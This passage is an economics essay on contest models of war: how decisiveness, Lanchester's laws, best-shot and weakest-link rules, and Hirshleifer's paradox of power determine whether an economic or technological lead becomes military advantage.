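In the example, the two sides differ in how much they want the prize. Hirshleifer notes that they could also differ in how effective or costly their efforts are, and a technological lead would be a difference of this kind. If two countries spend the same amount but one's weapons are 20 percent more effective, that country is in the same position as the leader with 120 against 100.

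### Where the randomness comes from

Each formula follows from an assumption about luck. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review derivations in which a side's performance combines its effort with a random shock, and the side that performs better wins. If the shock is added to effort and follows a bell-like curve called the type I extreme value distribution, the result is the difference form. If the shock multiplies effort and follows what they call the inverse exponential distribution, the result is the ratio form.

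In the ratio form, luck plays a smaller part when m is higher. A follower with resources of 100 against the leader's 120 wins whenever its luck is more than 1.2 times as good as the leader's. This happens 45 percent of the time when m = 1 and 14 percent of the time when m = 10.

Suppose two fleets of 120 and 100 ships must pass through storms before they fight. If the storms sink some fraction of each fleet, they matter just as much when both fleets are ten times larger, as in the ratio form. If they sink a certain number of ships, perhaps 10, they could easily decide a battle between the small fleets but would hardly affect one between fleets of 1,200 and 1,000. This is the difference form, in which the leader's odds therefore improve when both sides grow by the same factor.

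An intermediate case arises if storms strike each ship independently, because the losses then partly average out in a bigger fleet. A leader with a 69 percent chance at 120 against 100 would have about 76 percent at 240 against 200, roughly halfway between the original 69 percent and the 83 percent given by the difference form. So whether growth shifts the odds depends on whether the damage from accidents grows in proportion to the forces involved. A bad plan or a broken code can cripple a force of any size, which seems to me to favour multiplicative luck, at least for the accidents that decide whole campaigns.

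### Estimates from battles

Few people have tried to measure m in war. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated it from records of 315 European battles, with the size of each army and the winner, and from 188 engagements in the Second World War. The estimate was 0.70 (standard error 0.12) for the older battles and 3.42 (standard error 0.68) for the Second World War. Hwang calls the older battles seventeenth-century, though more than a third come from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701.

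With an m of 0.70, a side twice as strong as its enemy wins 62 percent of the time, and a side 20 percent stronger wins 53 percent. With an m of 3.42, the figures are 91 and 65 percent. Some of the difference between the two values of m probably comes from the data rather than from war becoming more decisive, because the estimates use different measures of strength. Hwang had only headcounts for the older battles, but for the Second World War he had ratios of combat power, a rating meant to cover more than the number of troops. A crude measure of strength makes battles look more random than they were, which lowers the estimate of m.

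Similarly, *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018), from the Dupuy Institute, compares two sets of historical battles, one from the Second World War, and finds that force ratios did not predict success well in either. Numbers alone may predict the winner poorly even where a fuller rating of combat power predicts it well.

Hwang's older battles also allow a test of the scaling question, because the armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 men. The ratio form fitted these battles clearly better than the difference form, but it picked the winner only slightly more often (68 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent). Hwang then fitted a broader family of functions with a parameter ρ, which includes the difference form at ρ = 0 and the ratio form as ρ approaches 1. If 2,000 soldiers face 1,000 and the smaller army gains one soldier, the larger army needs 2^ρ more soldiers to keep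 its odds, which is one in the difference form and two in the ratio form.

The estimate of ρ was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is close to the ratio form and far from the difference form. Luck that struck each soldier independently would correspond to a ρ of about 0.5, almost three standard errors below the estimate. For these battles, growth that left relative size unchanged does not seem to have helped the stronger side. Hwang could not repeat the test for the Second World War because the data file contains only ratios, with no information about scale.

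All such estimates have problems that better statistics can only partly fix. Jia and colleagues point out that researchers can't observe effort directly, so they have to use stand-ins such as troop numbers, casualties or money. Nobody has a good way to add morale, intelligence and logistics to a count of soldiers. The outcome can also affect the effort, since an army may hold troops back when it is clearly winning or give up when it is clearly losing. When Jia estimated contest functions from professional basketball, he dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then tend to rest their best players. Researchers studying war rarely have enough cases to drop some in this way.

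Military historians rated leadership and morale in the main collection of battle data after they knew who had won, another problem that Jia and Skaperdas (2011) discuss in *Technologies of Conflict*. They also report Rotte and Schmidt's (2002) estimates from this collection, in which better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by 45 percentage points, better morale by 27, and an increase of 1 in the force ratio by about 5. Hindsight may have inflated the figure for leadership, although the political scientists Reiter and Stam argue that this bias is not severe.

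Rotte and Schmidt's estimate for superior technology was minus 6 points, with a margin of error from about minus 29 to plus 17. That range includes a considerable advantage, so the estimate doesn't show that technology is useless in battle.

Even a good estimate of m for battles would not apply to wars. Suppose the leader has 120 units of resources against 100 and m = 3, so it wins each battle with probability 63 percent. If the battles are independent and winning the war takes four of seven, the leader wins the war 77 percent of the time, which corresponds to an m of almost 7 for the war. Luck tends to even out over more battles. But a long war also gives the follower time to catch up, which would shrink the leader's advantage in later battles.

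### Draws, allies and damage

The basic formulas treat attacker and defender alike. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version that multiplies each side's term by a weight. If the leader has 120 units of resources to the follower's 100 and m = 1, giving the defending follower 1.5 times the leader's weight lowers the leader's chance of winning from 54.5 to 44 percent. A side with a modest lead in resources may therefore be able to hold its own territory but not take its rival's.

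In the basic formulas somebody also always wins. Jia and colleagues give a version with draws, in which a constant s joins the two efforts in the denominator:

p1 = C1 / (s + C1 + C2)

With s = 100, the leader wins 37.5 percent of the time, the follower wins 31 percent, and the remaining 31 percent are draws. If both efforts double and s stays the same, draws fall to 19 percent and the leader's chance rises to 44 percent. In another version in their review, each side's chance of winning is C1/(C1 + cC2), with c greater than 1, and doubling both efforts doesn't change the odds. So when a ratio model allows for draws, the scale of effort can affect the odds, depending on how the model includes them.

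Third parties can matter more than either side's growth. Adding a term for each side extends the ratio form to contests with more than two sides, assuming a third side doesn't affect the relative odds of the first two. At m = 3, a leader with 120 units of resources facing two separate rivals with 100 each wins 46 percent of the time. If the rivals combine their resources, for a total of 200, the leader's chance of winning drops to 18 percent.

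*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) argues that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, because partners compete with one another and leave the work to each other. In its estimates, based on the escalation and outcomes of international disputes, demographic and economic characteristics are the most important determinants of a country's military effectiveness, ahead of regime type. This supports the idea that wealth contributes to military strength, though it concerns wealth in general rather than a lead in technology.

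Finally, the formulas divide a prize of fixed size, but wars destroy part of what the sides are fighting over. Larger arsenals may also do more damage. *Military Spending and War*, which covers 75 years of conflicts and defence budgets, finds that higher military spending leads to more battlefield casualties.

Because war destroys part of the prize, both sides can gain by settling. Suppose a war would destroy 30 percent of a prize worth 100. At m = 1, the leader can expect 38 from fighting and the follower 32, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the leader between 38 and 68. At m = 10, the range is 60 to 90. So the same 20 percent lead in effort can bring the leader much better terms without a war, if both sides believe that a war would be decisive.

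## When the best capability decides and when quantity does

The claim that only the best capability matters in security is most plausible for research, such as work on breaking ciphers. Even in a contest that goes to whichever side has the single best idea, the side with the smaller research budget will sometimes win, because research is partly luck.

### Drawing ideas at random

Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, discuss a tournament in which each side hires scientists and each scientist has one idea. The quality of every idea is a random draw from the same distribution. Each side enters its best idea, and the better entry wins. If the leader hires n1 scientists and the follower n2, the leader wins with probability

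p1 = n1 / (n1 + n2)

This is because each idea in the combined pool has the same chance of being the best, and n1 of them belong to the leader. With 120 scientists against 100, the leader wins 54.5 percent of the time, which is the ratio form with m = 1. Only the ranking of the ideas matters, so the odds are the same whether the ideas are all similar in quality or one in a thousand is revolutionary. The leader would need 99 times as many scientists as its rival to have a 99 percent chance of winning.

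Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, connected the ratio form both to tournaments like this one and to patent races, in which the first side to finish wins. Suppose each side in a race needs two years on average to make a breakthrough and has the same chance of making it at every moment. A leader that starts a year early has a 39 percent chance of finishing before the follower begins. If it doesn't, the two have equal chances from then on, so the year's head start gives the leader a 70 percent chance of winning overall.

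The value of m depends on how effort turns into ideas. If scientists duplicate each other's work, so that the number of distinct ideas grows only with the square root of the staff, m falls to 0.5 and the leader's 120 scientists win 52 percent of the time. Better scientists raise the leader's chance of winning. If each of the leader's scientists produces ideas as good as the best of three ordinary ones, its 120 scientists count as 360, and it wins 78 percent of the time.

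In these examples the size of each research programme is fixed in advance. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) instead lets each side pay for one idea after another until it is satisfied with what it has found. Suppose an idea costs 1 and the prize is worth 100. Two identical rivals then each search until they find an idea in the top 2 percent. This takes each of them 50 attempts on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize. Having more money doesn't help a side in this model, but cheaper research does. If the follower's ideas cost 20 percent more than the leader's, the same reasoning gives the leader a 58 percent chance of winning, compared with the 54.5 percent it gets from having 20 percent more scientists.

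Ozdenoren and Erkurt note that competition between AI laboratories doesn't quite fit their model, because a firm's earnings depend on how good its product is and more than one firm can profit. The second-best drug or chip can still make money, and the second-best cipher-breaker may also be useful if it works, but the second-best fighter aircraft will probably lose to the best one.

How much trouble this causes depends on how far the best idea is ahead of the runner-up, which depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed. Suppose the share of ideas better than some quality x falls in proportion to 1/x. The best idea is then more than twice as good as the runner-up half the time. If the share falls in proportion to 1/x^5, this happens only 3 percent of the time. The leader is equally likely to be ahead in both cases, but in the second its lead will rarely be large enough to matter much.

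### Old ideas, lags and copying

If a side can keep its old ideas, its chance of having the best one depends on all the research it has ever done. Suppose both countries employ 100 scientists, each of whom has one idea a year, and the leader started a year earlier. Three years after the leader starts, it has had 300 ideas and the follower 200, so the leader has a 60 percent chance of having the best one. After 20 years the totals are 2,000 and 1,900, and the early start gives the leader only a 51 percent chance.

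An early start keeps its value when research effort grows. If research doubles every year, a leader that starts with one team has 1, 2, 4 and 8 teams in its first four years, for a total of 15 team-years of work. A follower one year behind has 7. The leader then has the better idea with probability 68 percent, and its odds approach 2 to 1 over time. In general, a lag of L years with research doubling every T years gives the leader odds of 2^(L/T) to 1, which is the lead-ratio formula again. When only the best idea counts, a steady lag in a fast-growing field therefore gives the leader a lasting advantage, but at 2 to 1 the follower still has the better idea a third of the time.

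If old ideas become worthless, only current research counts. This hardly changes the leader's advantage when research effort keeps doubling, because 8 teams against 4 is also 2 to 1. If effort is steady, the leader loses its whole advantage as soon as the follower has as many scientists.

Copying changes the result much more. Suppose the leader has 15 team-years, the follower has 7, and each team has one idea a year. If only the follower can copy the other side's best idea at once, it is never behind. It is level 68 percent of the time, when the leader has the best idea, and ahead the other 32 percent, when the best idea is its own. If both sides copy at once, they are always level.

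A leader that has done more than twice as much research as the follower keeps only a small advantage if the follower learns each of its ideas a year late. Only the leader's latest 8 ideas are then still secret, and the leader is ahead when the best of all 22 ideas is one of those 8, which happens 36 percent of the time. The follower is ahead 32 percent of the time, and both have the best idea in the remaining 32 percent. This calculation assumes that knowing an idea is enough to use it, which is often false of weapons.

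### Sum, best shot and weakest link

A side's capabilities can combine in at least three ways. Its strength may be their sum, as with shells fired at a trench line. It may instead equal the best of them, which economists call the best-shot rule, or the worst of them, which is the weakest-link rule. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) recounts that Hirshleifer coined the last term in 1983 for dikes around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest dike however high the others are.

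Changing the rule can reverse which side is ahead. Side A in the earlier example, with capabilities of 11, 1 and 1 against three 10s, was slightly ahead under the best-shot rule and well behind under the sum. Under the weakest-link rule, its strength is 1 against 10, so it wins only 9 percent of the time if odds are again proportional to strength. A country with one brilliant laboratory and poor logistics is in A's position, and its chances depend on which of the two decides the war.

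Sandler (2006) applies these rules to alliances, counter-terrorism and weapon proliferation, and argues that the choice of rule can completely change what a government should do. For example, if several countries can supply a technology, export controls on it are only as strict as the laxest supplier's, so tightening the strictest country's controls achieves nothing.

Fu and Lu use chess as an example of a contest in which the worst moment counts, rather than the worst component. They suggest that people often blame a loss in top-level chess on the player's most harmful mistake, even if the player also made brilliant moves. They show that a contest decided by bad luck of this kind can produce the same ratio-form odds between two sides as one decided by the best idea, though the odds differ once a third side joins. Even good data on wars between two countries might therefore fit the ratio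 form without showing whether the winners did better at their best or had fewer disasters.

### When one breach is enough

An attacker often needs only its best attempt to succeed, while the defender must hold even its weakest position. If a defender has a 90 percent chance of holding each front and the fronts are independent, its chance of holding all of them is 35 percent with ten fronts and 12 percent with twenty.

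Clark and Konrad (2007) analysed this situation in *Asymmetric Conflict*, letting both sides choose how much to spend. They found that having many fronts is a considerable disadvantage for the defender. With enough fronts, even a defender with an advantage at every one has an expected gain of zero and sometimes surrenders without a fight.

Kovenock and colleagues restate the solution for contests in which each side's chance of winning a target is proportional to its effort. Suppose there are four targets, and keeping all of them is worth 200 to the defender, while taking at least one is worth 40 to the attacker. The defender spends 16.1 on each target and the attacker 3.2. The defender outspends the attacker five to one and holds any given target five times out of six, but it holds all four only 48 percent of the time. If success is worth 80 to the attacker instead, the defender gives up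 at the start 17 percent of the time, and the attacker wins about 74 percent of the time overall.

In that solution the attacker hits every target, because a little effort at each one gives a fair chance of succeeding by luck. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, remove luck by assuming that the larger force always wins at each target. They find that the attacker then strikes a single target at random, while the defender has to guard all of them. With the values of 200 and 40, the defender spends 80 on average and the attacker 16, and the attacker succeeds 40 percent of the time. The disadvantage of defending is smaller than before, but the defender still spends five times as much as the attacker.

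Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students, who played for money. When the larger force always won, attackers mostly concentrated on one target, as predicted. When luck played a part, they should have attacked all four targets, but they did so less than a quarter of the time. More than half of the time, they attacked one target or none. The students may have found it natural to concentrate when one success was enough. Generals might also do so, although they have more at stake and more time to think.

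The asymmetry favours the defender when it needs only one thing to survive. If a country has ten missile bases and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each, at least one base survives 65 percent of the time. Here the weakest-link rule applies to the attacker and the best-shot rule to the defender. A leader whose best capability is excellent therefore gains most where one success is enough, and much less where it has to succeed everywhere.

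### Lanchester's laws

Battles between large forces have traditionally been the main example of quantity deciding. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled them during the First World War. Let N1 and N2 be the numbers of units on each side, and q1 and q2 the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

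dN1/dt = −q2N2

dN2/dt = −q1N1

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives q1N1 dN1 = q2N2 dN2. Integrating both sides shows that throughout the battle

q1N1² − q2N2² = constant

If the constant is positive, the second side reaches zero first. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force does more shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side outnumbered 3 to 1 needs units nine times as good to draw. The economist Thayer Watkins retells an example of Lanchester's in which a machine gunner is worth 16 riflemen, yet replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine gunners rather than 63.

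Under the square law, even a small lead in numbers can produce a lopsided result. With equal quality, 120 units against 100 win with about 66 left, since 120² − 100² is about 66². Dividing a force is dangerous for the same reason. A force of 100 can beat 140 if it meets them as two separate groups of 70, finishing the first fight with about 71 units and the second with about 14.

The linear law applies when units fire into an area without aiming at anyone in particular. A crowded area then suffers more hits, so losses also depend on the number of targets:

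dN1/dt = −q2N1N2

dN2/dt = −q1N1N2

Here the ratio of the two sides' losses never changes, and q1N1 − q2N2 stays constant. Strength is quality times number, so a side outnumbered 3 to 1 needs units only three times as good. A series of duels, in which extra soldiers wait their turn, gives the same result.

If a leader has 20 percent more money, it might buy either 20 percent more units or units that are 20 percent better. Under the linear law, either choice makes it 1.2 times as strong. Under the square law, better units still make it 1.2 times as strong, but more units make it 1.44 times as strong. Being richer is then worth more than being more advanced, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that only the best capability matters.

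Real battles usually fall between the two laws. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay examine three things that weaken the square law: imperfect targeting, restrictions on how much of a force can deploy, and limited tolerance of losses. When 100 units face 300, the square law requires the smaller side to have nine times the quality. If a narrow pass lets only 100 of the 300 fight at a time, with reserves replacing losses, the smaller side needs five times the quality. Without the pass, the smaller side needs only 1.7 times the quality if it is willing to fight to the end and the larger side retreats after losing a tenth of its force.

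Lanchester's equations also leave out chance. When it is included, according to Brian McCue's book *Beyond Lanchester*, the final state that the square law predicts is one of the least likely outcomes. The Dupuy Institute's notice of the book, also titled *Beyond Lanchester*, reports that the mathematics of the law is unstable. The instability could come from early bad luck, because in the equations a side that loses a few units can return less fire and so loses even more. The 66 survivors above are therefore a poor forecast for any single battle, even if the larger side usually wins.

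The square law has one more exception, and it matters most for technology. If the leader's weapons have such long range that the follower cannot hit back, q2 is zero, and the follower's strength is zero however many units it has. Greater numbers then help the follower only if the leader runs out of ammunition.

### Placing a particular capability

One can roughly judge how much a capability depends on the best level of performance, and how much on quantity, by asking whether it has a threshold, whether it makes older stocks obsolete and whether fighting uses it up.

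A threshold is a level of performance below which a capability is worth little and above which further improvement adds little. For example, a cipher-breaking method is useless if it recovers no messages and can't get much better once it recovers all of them. Suppose each scientist has a 1 percent chance of finding such a method, and the leader again has 120 scientists against 100. The leader alone finds it 26 percent of the time, the follower alone 19 percent, both 44 percent, and neither 11 percent. If both sides do ten times as much research, both almost certainly succeed and the leader's advantage is gone. Leading in a threshold capability therefore mostly means having it first for a while, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Without a threshold, the leader's chance of having the best idea would stay at 54.5 percent even if both sides did ten times as much research.

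Obsolescence determines how much each side's older weapons count. In the three-year example at the start, the leader that kept spending 5 percent of its output on arms was only 2 percent ahead, because both sides still had their old weapons. If the new technology makes those worthless but both sides' recent purchases still count, the leader has 16.5 and the follower 15, a lead of 10 percent. If only weapons of the new type count and the follower can't yet build them, the leader has 16.5 and the follower has none.

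A new type of warship can also hurt the leading country by making its existing fleet obsolete. A country with 200 old warships loses more than a rival with 100, and the two then start again almost level. Britain faced this problem when it launched the battleship *Dreadnought*. An established power may therefore have good reason to delay a technology that it could introduce first.

How much a country gains from one good idea depends on whether fighting uses the capability up. Any number of a country's radio stations can use the same cipher-breaking method at once, and they can keep using it unless the enemy notices and changes the cipher. But a missile can hit only one target, so a technological leader with ten missiles that nobody can stop can destroy only ten targets, even if it needs to destroy a hundred.

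| Capability | Is there a threshold? | Does it make older stocks obsolete? | Does fighting use it up? | What counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for reading a cipher | Yes | No | Only if the enemy notices | The best method |
| Aircraft that the enemy can't hit | Yes | Yes, enemy air defences | Slowly | The best design, then enough aircraft |
| New type of warship | Not a sharp one | Yes, older ships | Slowly | The number of new ships |
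| Artillery shells | No | No | Yes | Stocks and production |

The answers can change during a war. An aircraft that the enemy can't hit changes rows once the enemy improves its air defences, because losses begin and numbers matter more. In the first row, a modest economic lead gives a country somewhat better odds of having the best method and little else. In the last row, 20 percent more output can become 20 percent more shells if the government spends it on shells.

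## How much of an economic lead goes into arms

In the contest examples so far, a leader with 20 percent more output also made 20 percent more military effort. This assumes that both countries spend the same share of their output on arms. But governments choose that share, and the poorer country's government may choose a larger one.

### A model of production and arms

Suppose two countries divide their resources (labour, land and machines) between arms and production, and one unit of resources makes either one unit of arms or one unit of output. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they then fight over. Their odds follow the ratio form with decisiveness m = 1. If G1 and G2 are the leader's and the follower's arms and R is their combined resources, the leader can expect to end up with

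V1 = G1/(G1 + G2) × (R − G1 − G2)

One more unit of arms improves the leader's odds but takes a unit of output out of the pool. The leader does best where the gain equals the loss:

G2/(G1 + G2)² × (R − G1 − G2) = G1/(G1 + G2)

The left side is the improvement in the leader's odds times the size of the pool. The right side is the lost unit of output times the leader's chance of winning, because the leader would have enjoyed that unit only if it won. Multiplying both sides by (G1 + G2)² gives

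G2(R − G1 − G2) = G1(G1 + G2)

The follower's condition is the same with G1 and G2 swapped. Adding the two conditions gives R − G1 − G2 = G1 + G2, so half of all resources go into arms. Substituting this into either condition gives G1 = G2. Each side puts R/4, a quarter of the joint resources, into arms, and neither could do better by changing its own arms alone.

If both countries have resources of 100, each puts 50 into arms. If the leader's resources rise to 120, each puts in 55. The leader spends a quarter of its extra 20 on arms, and the follower increases its arms spending by the same amount even though its resources haven't grown, so the odds stay even.

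### The paradox of power

The result holds for much larger differences in wealth. If one side has resources of 150 and the other has 50, each still puts a quarter of the total, or 50, into arms. That is everything the poorer side has and a third of what the richer side has. This leaves a pool of 100, and each side can expect half of it. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) used the title phrase for the tendency of poorer contenders to improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have good reason to fight harder.

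In this model, being richer than its rival gives a country no extra reason to arm. Each country gives up one unit of output for each extra unit of arms, and both are fighting over the same pool of output. The richer country contributes more to that pool, but it keeps its own output only if it wins.

Each side wants to arm with a share m/(2m + 2) of the joint resources, and the odds stop being even when the poorer side has less than that in total. At m = 1 the share is one quarter, so the odds become uneven once the richer side has more than three times as much as the poorer side. At m = 3 the share is three eighths, and the threshold falls to five thirds as much.

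Suppose the leader has 160 and the follower 20. The follower puts all 20 into arms and would put in more if it could. The leader puts in 40 whether m is 1 or 3, but its odds are 2 to 1 at m = 1 and 8 to 1 at m = 3.

If an 8 to 1 lead in resources becomes a 2 to 1 lead in income, the poorer side has still gained relative to the richer one. Hirshleifer concluded that the richer side extends its lead only if conflict is decisive enough. In this simple version, the threshold for decisiveness, m, is 3. At m = 3, a leader that starts 8 to 1 ahead also ends 8 to 1 ahead, and every other lead shrinks. A leader that starts 3 to 1 ahead ends 2.6 to 1 ahead at m = 3 but 3.7 to 1 ahead at m = 4. Hwang estimated m at 3.42 for battles in the Second World War. At that value, the richer side extends its lead only if it starts between about 3 and 50 times as rich as the poorer side.

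Even odds also depend on the assumption that the two countries' outputs simply add up. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out Hirshleifer's more general version, in which total income is

I = A(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

E1 and E2 are the resources each side puts into production, A is overall productivity, and s measures how well the two sides' work complements each other. Closer trade would raise s. At s = 1, the outputs add up as before. At s = 2, the side that already produces more adds less with each further unit, so it loses less income by arming. With resources of 150 against 50 and m = 1, the richer side then wins 61 percent of the time. Its 3 to 1 lead in resources still shrinks to about 1.6 to 1.

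### Leads in production and leads in arms

So far the leader has simply had more resources. A technological lead may instead make it better at producing civilian goods, at producing weapons, or at both. Suppose one unit of the leader's resources makes c times as much output as the follower's, and its arms are w times as effective per unit of resources. At m = 1, dividing one side's condition by the other's gives

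G2/G1 = √(wc)

leader's odds = wG1/G2 = √(w/c)

The table applies these formulas to two countries with resources of 100 each, where a lead means a factor of two.

| Leader's advantage | Resources in arms (leader, follower) | Total output | Leader's chance | Expected income (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 100 | 50% | 50, 50 |
| Production only | 44, 62 | 150 | 41% | 62, 88 |
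| Production and arms | 37.5, 75 | 150 | 50% | 75, 75 |
| Arms only | 41, 59 | 100 | 59% | 59, 41 |

A lead only in civilian production makes the leader less likely to win. The leader now gives up two units of output for every unit of resources it puts into arms, while the follower still gives up only one. The leader therefore arms less, and the follower arms more because there is more to win and its own trade-off hasn't changed.

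A lead in both production and arms is the same as having twice the resources, so the odds are even, as they are with resources of 150 against 50. At m = 3, however, a side with a lead in both wins 58 percent of the time, because 2 to 1 exceeds the limit of five thirds. A side with a lead in arms only wins 63 percent of the time, and one with a lead in production only wins 37 percent.

The table also shows why a country might want the civilian technology anyway. The civilian technology raises the leader's expected income from 50 to 62, slightly more than the 59 from better weapons. But the leader does better relative to the follower with better weapons, which leave the follower with 41, compared with 88 under the civilian technology.

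Skaperdas published a more general form of this result in 1992. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) restates it with a fisherman and a corn farmer. The one whose product adds more value earns more if property is secure, but if they have to fight over the total, that person gives up more by arming, so he arms less and gets the smaller share. If both have equal resources and the total is worth fish^(2/3) × corn^(1/3), the fisherman gets 67 percent of the value in a competitive market but 44 percent in a contest with m = 1.

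How much each country arms depends on how much value an extra unit of resources adds. A better technology doesn't always raise that value relative to the other side's. If fish and corn matter equally and total value is √(fish × corn), a net that doubles the catch multiplies the total by 1.41 however the two countries divide their resources. Neither then has a reason to arm differently, and the leader's chance of winning stays at 50 percent. With a lead in both production and arms, its chance is 61 percent. The drop to 41 percent in the table therefore requires the two countries' goods to be fairly easy to substitute for each other.

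Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, adds similar qualifications from his 1997 work with Constantinos Syropoulos. With more general production functions, the less productive country is not necessarily the more powerful one, though improvements in a country's productivity still tend to reduce its power. If countries dislike risk or make complementary goods, more resources usually bring more power. Skaperdas says the simple model fits the nomads of Central Asia, who produced little but repeatedly conquered richer settled states from Europe to China.

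A country might even refuse a better technology for this reason. Francisco Gonzalez found conditions under which a country would lower its consumption by adopting a superior technology, even a free one. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century but which was not in general use until the eleventh. The mill may have spread slowly for many other reasons. In the table, the leader is also better off with its civilian technology than without it.

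The model also assumes that a country has to make its own weapons. If the leader could instead sell its extra output abroad and buy arms with the proceeds, it would get twice as many arms, as well as twice as much output, from the same resources. Its civilian lead would then have the same effect as a lead in producing both arms and civilian goods, and its chance of winning would be 50 percent rather than 41.

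### When most output is safe

Countries rarely fight over everything both of them produce. Suppose each side keeps a fraction σ of its own output whatever happens, and only the rest goes into the pool. With equal productivity and m = 1, each side arms with

G = (1 − σ)R/4

Skaperdas and Vaidya derive the same expression for a fixed total income. With resources of 150 against 50 and σ = 0.5, each side keeps half of what it makes safe from the fight and puts 25 into arms, instead of the 50 it would spend if no output were safe. The odds are still even, but the leader ends up with 100 and the follower with 50. Safe output therefore protects the leader's wealth without improving its chances in the fight. It also helps a poor country match a rich one's arms, since the poor country now runs out of resources only when the leader is more than seven times as rich.

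A purely civilian lead hurts the leader's odds of winning even more when some output is safe. If each side has resources of 100, the leader is twice as productive as the follower, and half of all output is safe, the leader wins 37 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent when no output is safe. Its odds fall because arming now means giving up some output that it would have kept for certain. Although the leader is more likely to lose than the follower, it is now the richer side, with an expected income of 123 against the follower's 105.

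The prize may also lie outside both economies, like a disputed oil field. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* cover this case with m = 1. If the field is worth 100, each side spends 25 on arms and the odds are even, provided the poorer side has at least 25. If the poorer side has only 16, the richer side spends 24 and wins 60 percent of the time. A side whose arms are twice as effective wins 67 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when all output was at stake. By the same reasoning, a side that is twice as productive only in civilian goods wins 33 percent of the time.

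The effect of growth on military budgets also depends on what the rivals are fighting over. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken 2005) compares contests over what the rivals themselves produce with contests over a fixed prize. If both countries double their resources, they double their arms in the first kind of contest. In the second, they spend the same amount on arms as before, so the share of their output that goes to arms halves. Two growing economies should therefore spend a shrinking share of their output on a rivalry over a border province, unless the province becomes more valuable as they grow.

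### Taking turns and making peace

The equations assume that both sides choose their arms at the same time, but at m = 1 the result is the same if the leader commits first and the follower sees its choice. Suppose joint resources are 200. If the leader chooses 50 units of arms, the follower's best reply is 50, and the leader expects an income of 50. If the leader chooses 32 or 72, the follower's best reply is 48, and the leader expects an income of 48, so it still chooses 50.

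Peace has a larger effect on arms, though it doesn't necessarily reduce them. Two countries that expect to settle still arm to get better terms. In their symmetric model, Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, find that the sides always put more into arms to guard a settlement than to fight. A settlement avoids destruction and so leaves more to divide, which means each unit of arms secures more.

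In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, arms spending depends heavily on the terms of settlement. Suppose two countries have a joint income of 200, all of it open to seizure by either side, and a war would destroy 20 percent of it.

| What the countries expect | Arms on each side | Income of each after paying for arms |
|---|---|---|
| War | 40 | 40 |
| Settlement in proportion to the odds of winning | 50 | 50 |
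| Settlement that splits the savings from peace equally | 40 | 60 |
| The most peaceful settlement that can last | 10 | 90 |

In the last row, custom or law determines most of the division, and arms affect only a fifth of it. If arms mattered even less, neither side would have many arms, and one of them could gain by arming secretly and attacking. A settlement with no arms can last in this model only if war would destroy at least half of the contested income.

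In each row, both sides arm equally, no matter which contributed more of the income. Peace leaves both countries with more, but the richer one still gets no more of the contested income than the poorer one.

### Contests that repeat

A war can also remove the need to arm later. Skaperdas gives an example in which two countries compete for an output of 100 in each of two periods, and each must spend 20 on arms in any period they face each other. If they settle, each gets 50 − 20 = 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys 20 of the output, and each can expect half of the remaining 80, minus 20 for arms, which is 20. The winner then gets all 100 in the second period and needs no arms, so a country with even odds of winning can expect 50 from that period instead of 30.

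Each side loses 10 now from war and gains 20 later. Both prefer war if they value the future more than half as much as the present. Because the countries can't make a binding promise to stop arming, patience makes war more attractive here, though it usually helps cooperation.

Rivals can also divide the pool repeatedly without eliminating each other. Suppose each side's share equals its odds and becomes its resources for the next round. At m = 1, a leader that starts 3 to 1 ahead loses its whole lead in one round. At m = 3, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.6, 2.1 and 1.5, and the two sides are level after the fourth round. At m = 4, the ratio rises to 3.7, 4.9, 7.0 and 10.5 over the first four rounds and eventually levels off at about 235. A leader that starts 2 to 1 ahead still loses its lead at m = 4, so a temporary economic advantage can become permanent only if the contest is very decisive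 and the lead is already large.

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) finds that a balance between independent rivals lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise the balance may break down into disorder or give way to a hierarchy. Even where the ratio would have levelled off, the contest can end early if the follower's income falls below that minimum. At 235 to 1, or well before, the follower may be too poor to feed its army.

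### Do poorer rivals arm more heavily?

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) is the main laboratory test. In 24 experiments, 279 people divided their resources between production and conflict. Their choices were much closer to the model's equilibrium than to the cooperative solution, which earns the group more, and the results supported the paradox of power. Players moved somewhat towards cooperation, especially when they faced the same partner in every round. Rival countries also face each other for decades, so they may arm less than the model predicts.

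The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of world output, far below the 50 percent in the model with everything at stake. For the model to give 2.5 percent at m = 1, about 95 percent of output has to be safe. But then a poor country could afford to match the spending of a rival up to 79 times as rich, and the model predicts that nearly all pairs of rivals spend equal amounts.

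The table uses SIPRI's figures for 2025. The ratio of outputs is calculated from each country's military spending and the share of its output that this spending represents. If the paradox of power held exactly, every entry in the last column would be 1. If both rivals devoted the same share of output to arms, the last two columns would match.

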